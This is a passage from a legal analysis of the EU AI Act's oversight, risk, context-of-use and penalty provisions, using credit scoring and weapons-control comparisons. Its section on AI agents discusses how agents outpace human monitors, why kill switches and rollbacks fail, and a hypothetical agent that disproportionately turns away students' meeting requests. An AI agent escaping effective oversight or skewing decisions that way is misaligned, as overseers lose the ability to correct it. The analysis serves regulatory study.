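Checking whom a duty binds reveals rules that leave out many of the relevant organisations. For example, Article 26(8) bars public authorities from using a high-risk system if they find that it is not registered in the EU database as required, but Article 26 places no such duty on private companies.

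The hardest test to apply is whether anyone can check compliance. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", and Kowalczewska reports criticism that the Act gives providers procedures to follow but little guidance on what makes oversight effective. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) is about this problem.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) proposes a more concrete standard with four conditions. The overseer needs enough causal power over the system and its effects, suitable access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. An inspector could check causal power by seeing whether overrides change outcomes, and access by looking at what appears on the overseer's screen. Self-control and intentions are much harder to inspect, although workload and bonus schemes may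 provide some indirect evidence.

Numbers are easier to check. Boulanin and colleagues cite a staffing formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, who studied how many people a robot needs:

Nh = Nv + Np + 1

The number of people needed is one per vehicle, one per payload, and one safety officer. One drone with two payloads would need four people.

Article 14 contains only one number of this kind, a requirement that at least two competent people separately verify a biometric identification before a deployer acts on it. This rule doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

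Demanding numbers for every duty would be a mistake. Boulanin and colleagues warn that trying to express human control in technical detail may be counterproductive. A fairer test is whether an inspector could say what evidence would prove a breach of a duty.

### What a breach costs

Article 99(4) caps fines for breaching most high-risk duties at €15 million or, for a company, 3% of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. A bank with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €60 million.

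For small and medium-sized enterprises, the lower of the two figures applies, so the maximum for a software company with a turnover of €10 million is €300,000. The 2026 amendment extended this concession to somewhat larger firms, which the Act calls small mid-caps. These figures are all maximums, and authorities set the actual fine based on factors such as the gravity of the breach, the number of people affected and whether the firm was negligent.

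In Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, Article 99(4) sets the same maximum fine for breaches of providers' obligations under Article 16 and deployers' obligations under Article 26. It does not name Article 14, but Article 16(a) requires providers to make their systems comply with that article, so a provider that fails to do so faces the same maximum fine.

Article 27, which requires some deployers to assess the impact on fundamental rights before first use, is missing from the list. No other entry covers it indirectly, the way Article 16 covers Article 14. The legislators could have added Article 27 in 2026, when they added two duties under Article 25 to the list, but it is unclear whether they left it out deliberately.

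Deployers that ignore Article 27 may face penalties under national law. Article 99(1) requires member states to set effective, proportionate and dissuasive penalties for any infringement by operators, including deployers. A state could impose fines or rely on warnings or other non-monetary measures, so the consequences may differ between countries. If a market surveillance authority evaluates a system because it appears to present a risk, the authority can also order the deployer to correct any breach it finds, normally within 15 working days at most.

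Under Article 99(8), each member state decides how far fines apply to its own public authorities, so a public employment office might face no fine even for breaching Article 26. The EU's own institutions face fines of up to €750,000 under Article 100(3), whose broad wording probably covers Article 27 too.

On the penalty test, then, Article 26 passes for private deployers, while Article 27 fails unless national law supplies a clear penalty.

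## Assessing the provider's design duties

The provider's design duty under Article 14 is mainly a form of control in use, while those under Articles 9 and 15 are control by design because they mostly constrain the system itself. When supervision is weaker, control depends more on limits built into the system, so it matters how many of them the Act requires.

### What overseers must be able to do

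Article 14(1) requires providers to design high-risk systems, including the interface, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under Article 14(2), this oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, in particular those that remain after the provider has met the other design requirements.

Article 14(3)(a) covers oversight measures that the provider builds into the system "when technically feasible". The wording of Article 14 alone does not require the provider to build in every feasible measure, so the provider could leave a check to the bank's staff even if the software could do it.

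Article 14(4) is more specific. The provider must supply the system in a form that enables overseers to do five things.

| Paragraph | What the overseer must be able to do | Example in a bank |
|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(a) | Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor its operation | See that the software is rejecting far more applicants than last month |
| 14(4)(b) | Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on the output (automation bias) | Remember that a score can be wrong |
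| 14(4)(c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know what risk of default a score of 620 stands for |
| 14(4)(d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Approve a loan that the software would refuse |
| 14(4)(e) | Intervene, or halt the system in a safe state | Suspend scoring and pass waiting applications to staff |

A safe state is easy to picture for a factory robot but harder for credit-scoring software. Halting the software leaves people waiting for a loan decision, so halting is safe only if someone can decide their applications another way.

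Providers must enable these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", so not every system needs all of them in full. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* gives the example of software that assesses university applications. Staff using it may only need to be able to disregard the output and report problems to the provider, whereas a factory robot might need a stop button.

The same paper criticises the five items as a loose collection. The stop button is concrete, while "understanding" a system's limitations leaves much room for interpretation. The list also omits the system's input. A loan officer may interpret a score correctly and still not notice that someone mistyped the applicant's income.

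The provider's duty is also only to enable human oversight. If officers can override a score but never do, the provider has probably complied, unless its own design discourages them from doing so.

### The order of risk measures

Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management process. Under Article 9(5), the provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, as far as technically feasible. It must then add mitigation and control measures, where appropriate, for risks that it cannot eliminate. It must also give the deployer the information that Article 13 requires and, where appropriate, training.

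Suppose tests show that credit-scoring software is unreliable for self-employed applicants because the training data contained few of them. The provider should first try to improve the model with better data or make the software refuse such applications. If that doesn't solve the problem, it can have the software send those cases to a loan officer. A warning in the manual is also necessary, but it doesn't replace the other measures. The order matters because a warning is by far the cheapest measure.

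The provider may reduce a risk instead of eliminating it, as long as the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". Article 9(5) does not specify who judges this. Most providers of Annex III systems assess their own conformity, so they are the first to judge, although an authority can disagree later.

Article 9(3) limits the provider's risk management to risks that it can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through development, design or adequate technical information. If a bank pays its loan officers by the number of files they close, they will probably accept the system's scores without much thought. The provider can't change the bank's pay scheme, but it could tell the bank how long a proper check takes, so the limit excludes less than it seems to. The limit is also fair, because a provider should not be responsible for how another firm pays its staff. But Article 9 does not make anyone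 responsible for the remaining risk, so other provisions have to cover it.

### The weapons parameters compared

Boulanin and colleagues list fail-safes and limits on a weapon's targets, duration, area and effects. Each has a rough counterpart among the provider's duties.

| Limit on a weapon | Closest duty of the provider | Does it limit what the system can do? |
|---|---|---|
| Type of target | State the intended purpose (Article 13(3)); use data that represent the people concerned (Article 10(3)) | No. The software may still score applicants it does not suit |
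| Duration | State the expected lifetime and the maintenance needed (Article 13(3)) | No. The software need not expire or pause for a review |
| Area | Use data that reflect the geographical and functional setting, as far as the purpose requires (Article 10(4)) | No. Software made for one country may still run in another |
| Effects | Achieve appropriate accuracy (Article 15(1)); bring the remaining risk to an acceptable level (Article 9(5)) | Partly. The Act sets no general cap on the number or size of decisions |
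| Fail-safe | Make the system as resilient as possible (Article 15(4)); let a person halt it (Article 14(4)(e)) | Partly. An automatic shutdown is optional |

For the first three, the provider mostly has to use suitable data and describe the system properly. These duties are useful, but naming an area in a weapon's manual doesn't restrict the weapon to that area. The Act also has no express counterpart to the most basic requirement of the weapons scheme, that users can restrict the parameters themselves. A bank that wants to limit its software to loans under €10,000 may find that the software has no such setting. Its staff would then have to rely on their ability under Article 14(4)(d) not to use the system in a particular case.

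Article 15(4) is stricter about systems that keep learning after sale. Their providers must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, a credit model that learns only from loans the bank granted gets no data on whether rejected applicants would have repaid. The experts at SIPRI's 2024 workshop came close to agreeing on a ban on weapons that keep learning, whereas the Act allows the systems it covers to keep learning and regulates the side effects.

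### Whether the Act requires hard limits

A hard limit is one the system can't exceed, even if its users overlook something. The Act comes closest to describing such limits in Recital 73 (artificialintelligenceact.eu), which states that oversight measures should, where appropriate, guarantee "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself". A recital helps people interpret the articles but doesn't create a duty by itself, and Article 14 doesn't repeat the phrase.

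The better argument for hard limits relies on Article 9(5). If the provider knows that its software is unreliable for self-employed applicants, and a few lines of code would make it refuse to assess them, a warning alone would be difficult to defend. This argument applies only to risks that the provider has identified or should have identified, and the provider can also reply that it reduced the risk in some other way.

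For biometric identification, the Act also requires the oversight measures to ensure that the two-person check in Article 14(5) takes place wherever it applies. A provider could meet this requirement with a technical lock.

The Act mainly requires that people can observe a system and stop it. A practical reason for this is that the same articles apply to exam marking, border control and medical devices, and no single list of limits would suit them all. Still, the legislators could have required every provider to consider each kind of limit and record why it left any out.

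### Checklists and experiments

Auditors can check documentation, cybersecurity and accuracy against fixed standards, but it is harder to check whether human oversight is effective. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two approaches, with many possibilities in between.

The first is a checklist, in which an auditor turns Article 14 into items such as whether there is a stop button and whether overseers have had adequate training and been told about over-reliance. This is quick and cheap, but it shows only that the arrangements exist. It is also hard to know where the list should end, since an auditor could add items on overseers' skills or the maximum length of a shift.

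The other approach is an experiment. Overseers work with the system for a set time, and researchers measure whether they notice faulty outputs, intervene when necessary and override only the decisions that are wrong. Suppose a provider plants 50 wrong scores among 1,000 loan applications. The officers correct 40 of them, but they also override 200 scores that were right. Only one override in six was justified, even though the software would pass the checklist.

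Experiments can also compare designs, such as different ways of explaining a score. But they need people trained in psychology or human–computer interaction, and the results may not carry over to another setting. It's also unclear how often to repeat them, for example after each software update or change of staff. Some questions have no agreed right answer to measure against. Fairness, for example, has several definitions, and a system cannot satisfy all of them at once.

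Langer and colleagues suggest combining the approaches, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives unclear results. This seems the wrong trigger, because a checklist is most misleading when it gives a clear pass. It would be better to choose systems for experiments according to how much harm a missed error could do.

Testing is also difficult for providers because they must do it before the first sale, usually without the deployer's own staff. An experiment with stand-ins can show that the design makes effective oversight possible, as Article 14(1) requires of the provider, but not that a particular bank's officers will oversee the system well.

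Article 9 gives some support to the view that a checklist is not enough. In Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, Article 9(6) requires testing to ensure that a system complies with all the requirements in its section of the Act, including Article 14. Article 9(8) requires providers to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined beforehand, and checking that a system has a stop button doesn't test it against such a threshold. However, the legislators may have been thinking only of accuracy, and a provider could argue that the thresholds don't apply to oversight.

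Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if auditors accept a justification that the company constructs afterwards.

### The European standard on human oversight

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are writing standards for the Act through a joint committee called JTC 21. Human oversight was originally part of a broader document. In February 2026, VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), from the German electrical engineering association, still described EN 18229-1 as the standard expected to cover it. Human oversight now has its own draft, prEN 18229-3. DIN, the German standards institute, published this draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

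As of early December 2026, the standard is still a draft, so following it does not yet give a provider the presumption of conformity. The draft standard on risk management, which bears on Article 9, went out for comment in May, according to CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). The quality management standard is further along. The Commission announced on 19 October that its reference had appeared in the EU's Official Journal, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

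In the table of contents that DIN published, the committee divides oversight measures into three categories: reviewing outputs afterwards, intervening after an alert, and monitoring continuously. Providers would apparently have to consider how quickly a person must react, whether overseers might be overloaded, and what to do when real-time intervention is technically infeasible. Disregarding, overriding and reversing an output each have their own clause, as does moving to a safe state.

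Two other clause headings relate to the weaknesses of Article 14. A clause on testing for automation bias follows the one on awareness of it, which suggests that a warning notice will not be enough. Another clause, for remote biometric identification, covers the technical prevention of unreviewed outputs, which sounds like a hard limit.

The standard is unlikely to settle how effective human oversight must be. According to BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the standard is mainly for organisations that place systems on the market or put them into service, and is not specific to any sector. A single document that covers both loans and border checks can hardly set the share of errors that an overseer must catch. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes the same problem in the technical standard for accuracy, which provides metrics and methods but no threshold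 for putting a system on the market.

They also note that JTC 21 draws its members largely from industry, while academics and civil society groups often lack the resources to take part. On 27 November 2026, the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Participation and transparency matter because the standard may in practice determine what "effective" means. But the presumption of conformity is rebuttable, so in a dispute a court would still have to examine whether the system meets Article 14(1).

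Until the harmonised standards are ready, providers can consult non-binding advice. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, issued an interim guide to human oversight in December 2025. DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) is a draft of international guidance.

### AI agents and Article 14

AI agents pursue goals by taking a series of actions with limited supervision. Article 14 applies to an agent only if the agent is high-risk. An agent that runs a company's recruitment would normally be high-risk, and it might decide for itself which tools to use to check candidates and which candidates to filter out.

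Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 14(4) presupposes a kind of control that is hard to establish over agents. Overseers would have to follow an agent's behaviour in real time, but agents can act faster and on a larger scale than people can follow, sometimes together with other agents. People also have only a limited understanding of how agents reach decisions.

Overseers would also have to be able to halt the agent or reverse its actions. A kill switch that responds to certain events requires someone to specify those events in advance, which is often impossible when an agent meets new situations. A rollback needs a safe state to return to, and there may be none if, for example, the agent has disclosed a confidential file. Close supervision would remove much of the reason for using an agent. A company that builds an agent on another firm's model may also not get enough information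 about the model to help overseers understand it.

The point about kill switches applies more to automatic fail-safes than to the stop button in Article 14(4)(e), since a person can press a button without foreseeing why it would be needed. But the person has to notice the problem in time, so the argument about speed and scale is more serious.

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) agree that approving every action defeats the purpose of an agent and that reviewing patterns afterwards comes too late to prevent some harms. They therefore want people to do much of the oversight before the agent acts by writing what they call a normative agenda. The agenda sets out the agent's purposes, what the agent may and may not do, which values and commitments it must respect, and when it must hand over to a person. Afterwards, people inspect what the agent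 did and revise the agenda.

The main example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. It has a good reason for every meeting it declines, but over a week it turns away a disproportionate number of students who need supervision. Nobody would notice this by checking one refusal at a time. An agenda that gives students priority might prevent it, and inspecting the week's decisions together could reveal it.

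Article 14(1) concerns oversight while a system is in use, which Baum and colleagues take to include giving an agent its task and inspecting the result. They then match their design requirements to Article 14(4). People must be able to inspect the agent's course of action, which corresponds to monitoring in 14(4)(a), and to express the agenda in a form the agent can follow, which supports interpretation under 14(4)(c). Being able to change the agenda, together with tripwires and automatic handovers, supports overriding and stopping under 14(4)(d) and (e). They do not match any requirement to 14(4)(b), on over-reliance, although someone who trusts a well-written agenda may well stop checking the results.

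By default, the deployer would write the agenda and the provider would build a system that can follow it. The provider could also supply a default agenda and ready-made limits.

The reply shows that Article 14 can be read to fit agents, but it does little to show that current agents comply. Baum and colleagues think that present systems probably fall short of their requirements. They conclude that companies should defer high-risk uses of agents if anticipatory oversight is necessary and providers can't yet deliver it. They also concede that agendas and inspection records can create an illusion of control. The two papers are therefore closer in practice than they first appear, and neither gives a provider much support for selling a high-risk agent now.

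Under the weapons scheme, the part of the agenda that sets what an agent may do counts as control by design, much like the limits a commander sets before an attack. If courts accepted this reading, Article 14 would require providers of high-risk agents to make hard limits possible, even though it never mentions such limits.

### The four tests

On the first test, the Act clearly requires providers to make systems observable and stoppable. Its only duty to set hard limits is the conditional one that follows from Article 9(5), so control by design is weaker here than control in use.

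It is easier to determine whom the duties bind. They apply to all providers of high-risk systems, large or small, with exemptions for older systems and certain regulated products.

The third test gives the most uneven result. An inspector can try the stop function, override a score and compare the system's accuracy with the figure in the manual. Article 11 also requires technical documentation that demonstrates compliance, so the inspector can see which risks the provider identified and how it dealt with them. But finding out whether people can oversee the system effectively would probably take an experiment, which the Act doesn't clearly require.

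Breaches of Articles 9 and 15 carry the same maximum fine as breaches of Article 14, so a provider that leaves out a necessary stop function runs a real risk of being fined. But if the function exists and overseers rarely notice when to use it, the provider can argue that its measures were appropriate and proportionate. An authority will find that hard to disprove until there is a recognised test of oversight.

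## Assessing the limits on where and when a system is used

A provider can test its credit-scoring software thoroughly and still have no control over which applicants a bank will score with it three years later. Control by context can limit whom the software scores, which decisions its scores inform, and the country and period in which it is used. Many provisions of the AI Act refer to the context of use, but most only require a firm to consider it, and few require anyone to restrict or change it.

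### What providers must consider

Article 10(4) is the most detailed of these provisions. The provider's training, validation and testing data must take into account the particular features of the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" where it intends the system to be used. The Act doesn't define these four adjectives. For credit scoring, the geographical setting is presumably the country whose wages and credit registers the data reflect, and the behavioural setting is how people there borrow and repay. The functional setting could be whether the score decides on the loan or only on the interest rate. "Contextual" might cover the rest, such as whether people apply in a branch or on a phone.

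The duty applies only as far as the intended purpose requires. Under Article 42(1), authorities must presume that a system meets the duty if the provider trained and tested it on data that reflect the intended setting. A firm that used Portuguese data and sells to Portuguese banks benefits from this presumption. If a Polish bank buys the same software, the presumption does nothing for that bank's customers, because the article concerns the setting the provider intends.

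Article 9(5) requires providers, when reducing the risks of use, to give "due consideration" to the knowledge and training they can expect of the deployer and to the "presumable context" of use. The word "presumable" is realistic because providers often have to guess the context.

Providers must also consider settings they did not intend. In Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, Article 9(2) requires them to evaluate the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as banks scoring small businesses with software made for consumers. It is less clear whether providers must then act on those risks. Article 9(2)(d) requires measures only against the risks of intended use, while Article 9(5) refers to all the risks the provider has identified and evaluated.

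Two other articles require the system to suit its surroundings. Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the "context of use", among other things. For example, a border guard with seconds to react to an alert needs a different screen from a loan officer with two days. Article 15(4) requires resilience to errors and inconsistencies in the environment as well as in the system.

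These provisions shape the data, the risk measures, the oversight tools and the software, but they are not really control by context, because a bank can still use the resulting system in the wrong place. The provider can do little more about a customer's circumstances, because Article 9(3) limits its risk management to design, development and technical information.

### What deployers must do

According to Recital 93, deployers should be involved because they know more precisely how they will use a system and whom it will affect, including vulnerable groups, so they can identify significant risks that the provider did not foresee. *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence*, a 2025 report by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), likewise finds that the risks vary with the area and context of use. Boulanin and colleagues reason similarly when they reject control at earlier stages as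 a substitute for control at the point of use. If the recital is right, the Act's main duties concerning where and when a system is used should fall on deployers.

Article 26(4) comes closest to a general duty on deployers to limit where and when they use a system. To the extent that deployers control the input data, they must ensure that it is relevant and sufficiently representative in view of the system's intended purpose. They must achieve this, not just consider it. A bank that feeds business accounts into software made for private applicants would probably breach the duty, so the article indirectly restricts where the bank can use the software.

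The duty has two gaps. First, the bank may not control the input at all if the software collects its data directly from a credit register. Second, the bank must judge its data against the system's intended purpose, not the conditions under which the provider tested it. Suppose the manual allows consumer loans throughout a country, but the provider tested mostly on people with permanent jobs. A bank whose customers are mainly seasonal workers can comply with Article 26(4) by supplying accurate, relevant data about each of them, even though nobody knows how well the scores work for them.

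It is also unclear what "sufficiently representative" means for a single loan application, since one applicant's data can't represent a group. The phrase makes more sense when a deployer supplies a batch of data. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) leave the duties of providers and deployers to later guidelines, which may clarify this.

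Article 4, on AI literacy, also requires providers and deployers to take context into account when they help their staff understand AI. This duty already applies, but it concerns staff knowledge and doesn't restrict what staff do. The 2026 amendment also weakened it. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure a sufficient level of literacy as far as possible, but now they must take measures that support its development.

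### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 requires some deployers to examine their own setting before they use a system. The duty applies to public bodies and to private organisations that provide public services, if they use a system from Annex III. It also applies to anyone who uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. It therefore applies to the bank in the running example.

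Article 27 does not require most private deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. A supermarket chain that ranks job applicants is exempt, and so is a haulage company that uses AI to evaluate its drivers. The article also excludes systems for critical infrastructure such as electricity supply, even if a public body runs them. The article covers only Annex III systems, so a public hospital does not have to carry out the assessment for a diagnostic tool that is high-risk solely as a medical device.

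The assessment has six parts.

| Part of the assessment | What a bank might write |
|---|---|
| (a) The process in which it will use the system | Loan officers see the score after they have checked the applicant's income |
| (b) The period and frequency of use | Three years, for about 20,000 applications a year |
| (c) The people and groups it is likely to affect in the specific context | Private applicants, including seasonal workers and recent migrants |
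| (d) The specific risks of harm to them | The software may refuse migrants because they have a short credit history |
| (e) How it will carry out human oversight | An officer reviews every score close to the cut-off |
| (f) What it will do if the risks materialise | Re-examine the refusals, with a named manager in charge of complaints |

Part (d) comes close to the check that Article 26(4) lacks. The bank must take into account the information in the provider's instructions, so if the instructions report poor accuracy for people with short credit histories, the bank can hardly leave that risk out. Part (b) resembles a limit on duration, but it only requires the bank to describe the period of use. The bank could write "ten years", and the article doesn't require it to stop when the period ends. No part specifically covers the area of use.

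The duty applies to the first use. In similar cases, the deployer may rely on an earlier assessment or on one by the provider. This saves work, but relying on the provider's assessment is in some tension with recital 93, because the provider knows less about the context. How far deployers can rely on existing assessments will largely depend on how strictly authorities interpret "similar".

The deployer then notifies the market surveillance authority of the results and submits a completed template. The deployer does not need the authority's approval. If the assessment reveals a serious risk, Article 27 does not prohibit the deployer from using the system, though other rules may.

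The deployer must update the information if it "considers" that one of the six parts has changed or is out of date. So the deployer decides when an update is due, and there is no fixed review date. A bank that never looks at its mix of applicants may never notice a change. The paragraph on notification doesn't mention updates, so the authority may be left with an old version.

Article 27 also doesn't require the deployer to consult the people concerned. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), an expert note for EU-funded researchers, devotes a section to their participation. Seasonal workers might well know things about their incomes that neither the bank nor the software company has thought of.

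In 2026 the European Union changed only two paragraphs of Article 27, both about paperwork. If a data protection impact assessment already meets part of the duty, the deployer may now refer to its relevant sections or copy them into the fundamental rights impact assessment. The official template must allow for this where relevant. The six parts of the assessment and the list of deployers who must carry it out stayed the same. The European Commission has asked for comments on a draft of the template (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*).

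### Biometric identification by police

The Act's rules on police use of facial recognition and similar technology are the best evidence against calling this layer thin. Article 5 prohibits police from using it to identify people remotely in real time in publicly accessible spaces, except to search for missing people or victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. Even for these purposes, the member state must first have passed a law that allows it.

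Police may use the technology only to confirm the identity of a specific person they are looking for. Each use needs authorisation from a court or an independent administrative authority, which may grant it only if the use is limited to the time, area and people strictly necessary. In an urgent case, police can start without authorisation and request it within 24 hours. If authorisation is refused, they must stop immediately and discard the data and results.

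Suppose police are looking for an abducted child. They might get permission to run facial recognition at one railway station for six hours, but probably not on every camera in the city for a month. If 20,000 people pass through the station in that time and the software wrongly matches one in 10,000, police can expect about two false alarms. At the same error rate, if the city's cameras record 500,000 passers-by a day for 30 days, they can expect about 1,500. Limits on area and time therefore reduce the number of errors as well as the intrusion, even if the software stays the same.

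Article 26(10) covers later searches, in which police look for a suspect or convicted person in existing recordings. They must request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours, except when they are initially identifying a potential suspect from objective facts directly linked to the offence. Each use must be limited to what is strictly necessary to investigate a specific offence. Police may never run untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a genuine threat or a specific missing person.

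| | Autonomous weapon | Real-time identification (Article 5) | Later search (Article 26(10)) | Other high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area | A specific area | The area strictly necessary | No separate limit | No general limit |
| Duration | Limited, and stricter as conditions become less predictable | The period strictly necessary | No separate limit | No general limit |
| Targets or people | A narrow target profile | One specifically targeted person | A link to a specific crime, threat or missing person | Whoever falls within the intended purpose |
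| Who sets the limits | Designers and commanders | A court or independent authority | A court or administrative authority | Mainly the provider, in its instructions |

Boulanin and colleagues want limits on area and duration mainly to make a weapon's effects more predictable. The limits in Article 5 have a somewhat different aim, to keep an intrusion proportionate. But Article 5 is stricter than their scheme in one respect, because somebody outside the police has to approve the limits, while a commander can usually set the limits on a weapon without asking a court.

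Article 5 of the Act also bans software that infers emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. A market researcher may use such software to see how volunteers react to an advertisement, but an employer may not use it on staff in a meeting. This limit on place binds private firms and has applied since February 2025. The ban on social scoring also restricts the transfer of scores between settings, since it covers scores based on social behaviour or personality that lead to unfavourable treatment in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from.

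These rules show that control by context is workable in civilian law, but not that the Act requires it in general, because they cover only a handful of practices that the legislators found especially dangerous. The limits on real-time identification do not apply to a shop that uses facial recognition to spot shoplifters, although data protection law restricts that. Requiring a court order for every piece of credit-scoring software would be absurd, so a fair comparison is with a much lighter duty.

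### The argument that the layer is thin

Such a duty might require deployers to confirm, before first use, that their setting resembles the one in which the provider tested the system. It might also require them to stop or restrict use if the setting later changes so much that the test results no longer apply. Outside the special cases above, the Act does not require deployers to do either.

Suppose a bank buys scoring software in 2028 for consumer loans in one country. Two years later, the largest employer in the bank's region closes, and a third of the bank's applicants now live on temporary contracts. The software, the type of loan and the country are unchanged. The bank still follows the manual, and its input data is still relevant to the intended purpose. Under Article 27, the bank has to update its assessment if it considers that the affected groups or the risks have changed. Under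 Article 26(5), it must suspend use of the software once it has reason to think that the software may present a risk as defined in the Act. But no provision requires it to compare the new applicants with those in the provider's tests, which is how it would discover such a change or risk.

The Act treats changes to the software quite differently from changes to its surroundings. Under Article 25, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its new provider, with all of a provider's duties. Changing a system's purpose can have the same effect if it turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one. An equally large change in the surroundings has no comparable legal effect if the software and its purpose stay the same, although it makes little difference to the applicants which kind of change made the scores unreliable.

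Under Article 3(53), a provider that tests a system in real-world conditions needs a plan that describes the test's geographical area, population and period. A deployer doesn't have to define all three for ordinary use, which may affect far more people for much longer.

The weapons scheme suggests that credit scoring needs more attention to the setting than many other uses. Boulanin and colleagues ask how well users can observe the environment while the weapon operates. A bank cannot observe its environment well, because it may learn only after months or years that a borrower cannot repay, and it gets no such feedback on applicants it refused. Here their scheme would put more weight on human supervision and on limits built into the system, but the Act makes most built-in limits optional.

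A strict duty would be impractical because settings change all the time, and a bank that had to stop for each change could not lend. A threshold would largely solve this problem. The legislators already use one for software, where only substantial modifications count. They could have required deployers to carry out a short check before first use, once a year and after any major change.

### Whether other rules fill the gap

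The Act can require a deployer to stop using a system when its setting changes, because the instructions for use bind the deployer. If the instructions restrict the software to applicants with permanent jobs, a bank that uses it to score seasonal workers breaches Article 26(1). But this restriction exists only if the provider writes it, and a provider that wants to sell to many banks has a commercial reason to describe the setting broadly.

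Data protection law offers a wider substitute. Article 35 of the EU's data protection regulation requires an impact assessment when processing personal data is likely to create a high risk for people. Automated evaluations that lead to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects are a standard example, so the supermarket chain that ranks job applicants would normally need an assessment. The chain must describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks and plan measures against them. It must also review the assessment at least when the risk changes.

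The data protection assessment is stronger than Article 27 in one way. If a high risk would remain despite the planned measures, the organisation must consult the data protection authority before it starts the processing, and the authority can prohibit it. Article 26(9) of the AI Act also requires deployers to use the provider's information in their data protection assessment where they have to carry one out. A careful employer would then see, for example, that the software performs badly for applicants with foreign qualifications.

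The weakness is that the assessment starts from the data, and the law does not expressly require the employer to check whether the provider tested the software in a comparable setting. A careless employer could write many pages about storage periods and access rights without considering this. FRA (2025) found a similar gap among providers. They generally knew about the risks to privacy, data protection and non-discrimination, but many did not consider the wider implications for fundamental rights. No assessment is required for systems that process no personal data, such as some that manage electricity supply.

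The two assessments overlap but aren't interchangeable. DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, from a Catalan data protection website, combines them in one document but treats the need for each as a separate question. The 2026 amendment similarly lets deployers reuse parts of one assessment in the other without merging the two.

Sectoral law varies more, and banking law comes closest to the missing duty to match a model to its setting. Under Article 174 of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation, banks that use statistical models to rate their own credit risks must build them on data representative of their actual borrowers and regularly check them against what happened to the loans. This shows that such a duty is practicable, at least for large firms with good data, but Article 174 covers only banks that calculate their capital requirements in this way. The AI Act also relies on financial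 regulation, treating a bank's monitoring duty under Article 26(5) as fulfilled if the bank follows the relevant rules on internal governance.

Product law is less helpful. For sectors such as civil aviation, the Commission must take the Act's design requirements into account when it writes detailed rules. These include Article 10(4) on data, which requires providers to consider the setting during design. They do not include the deployer's duties in Articles 26 and 27, even though the deployer is the organisation that knows the setting.

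Article 2(11) allows member states and collective agreements to protect workers better than the Act does when employers use AI. Some countries may therefore restrict when and where employers can use AI systems. Job applicants may benefit little from this, since they are often not yet workers under national law and have no works council to represent them.

Together, these replies narrow the gap considerably for banks and public bodies, but less for private firms outside finance. The main safeguards for those firms are the provider's manual and a data protection assessment that may not cover the issue. Many firms are in this position because Annex III covers recruitment and the management of workers.

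### The four tests

Control by context does well on whether duties exist only if one counts duties to consider the setting. Actual restrictions on where and when a system is used apply to police use of biometric identification and a few prohibited practices. For everything else, restrictions come from Article 26(4) and any limits the provider's instructions contain.

The duties are also spread unevenly. All providers of high-risk systems must consider the intended setting, and all deployers are responsible for the input data they control. But most private deployers do not have to carry out the impact assessment, although the reason given for it in recital 93 applies equally to a supermarket chain and a public employment office.

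An inspector could check the limits on real-time identification fairly easily. Article 12(3) requires remote biometric identification systems to be able to record when each use starts and ends, so the inspector can compare the log with the period that the court authorised. Under Article 27, an inspector can easily see whether a bank filled in all six parts of the impact assessment, but would find it hard to prove that the bank should have noticed a change. Breaches of Article 26(4) are only sometimes easy to identify. Entering business accounts into consumer software is an obvious error, but the Act sets no measure of "sufficiently representative" input data. "Due consideration" under Article 9(5) is the vaguest requirement, and an inspector would have to look for evidence of it in the technical documentation.

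Breaches of Articles 10 and 26 can lead to fines, but Article 27 is not on the general list of provisions that carry them. There is one narrow exception, for certain systems built on general-purpose models. The Commission's AI Office supervises these systems, including their use within the company group that developed both the system and the model. Under the new Article 75c, it can fine these companies for breaching any applicable provision, including Article 27. In some member states, police forces, as public authorities, may face no fine even for breaching the Act's strictest limits on time and place.

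## Assessing the deployer's duties while the system is running

If a bank's applicants change and no rule makes the bank check whether its software still suits them, the people supervising the software may be the last safeguard. Article 26 of the AI Act requires the deployer, here the bank, to choose these people, monitor the system and suspend it if it becomes too risky.

### How the deployer's duty grew

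The Commission's proposal of April 2021 gave deployers, then called "users", no direct duty of human oversight. They had to follow the provider's manual and monitor the system. If the manual required little oversight, a bank using the system could provide little and still comply. The need for overseers to have competence, training and authority appeared only in a recital.

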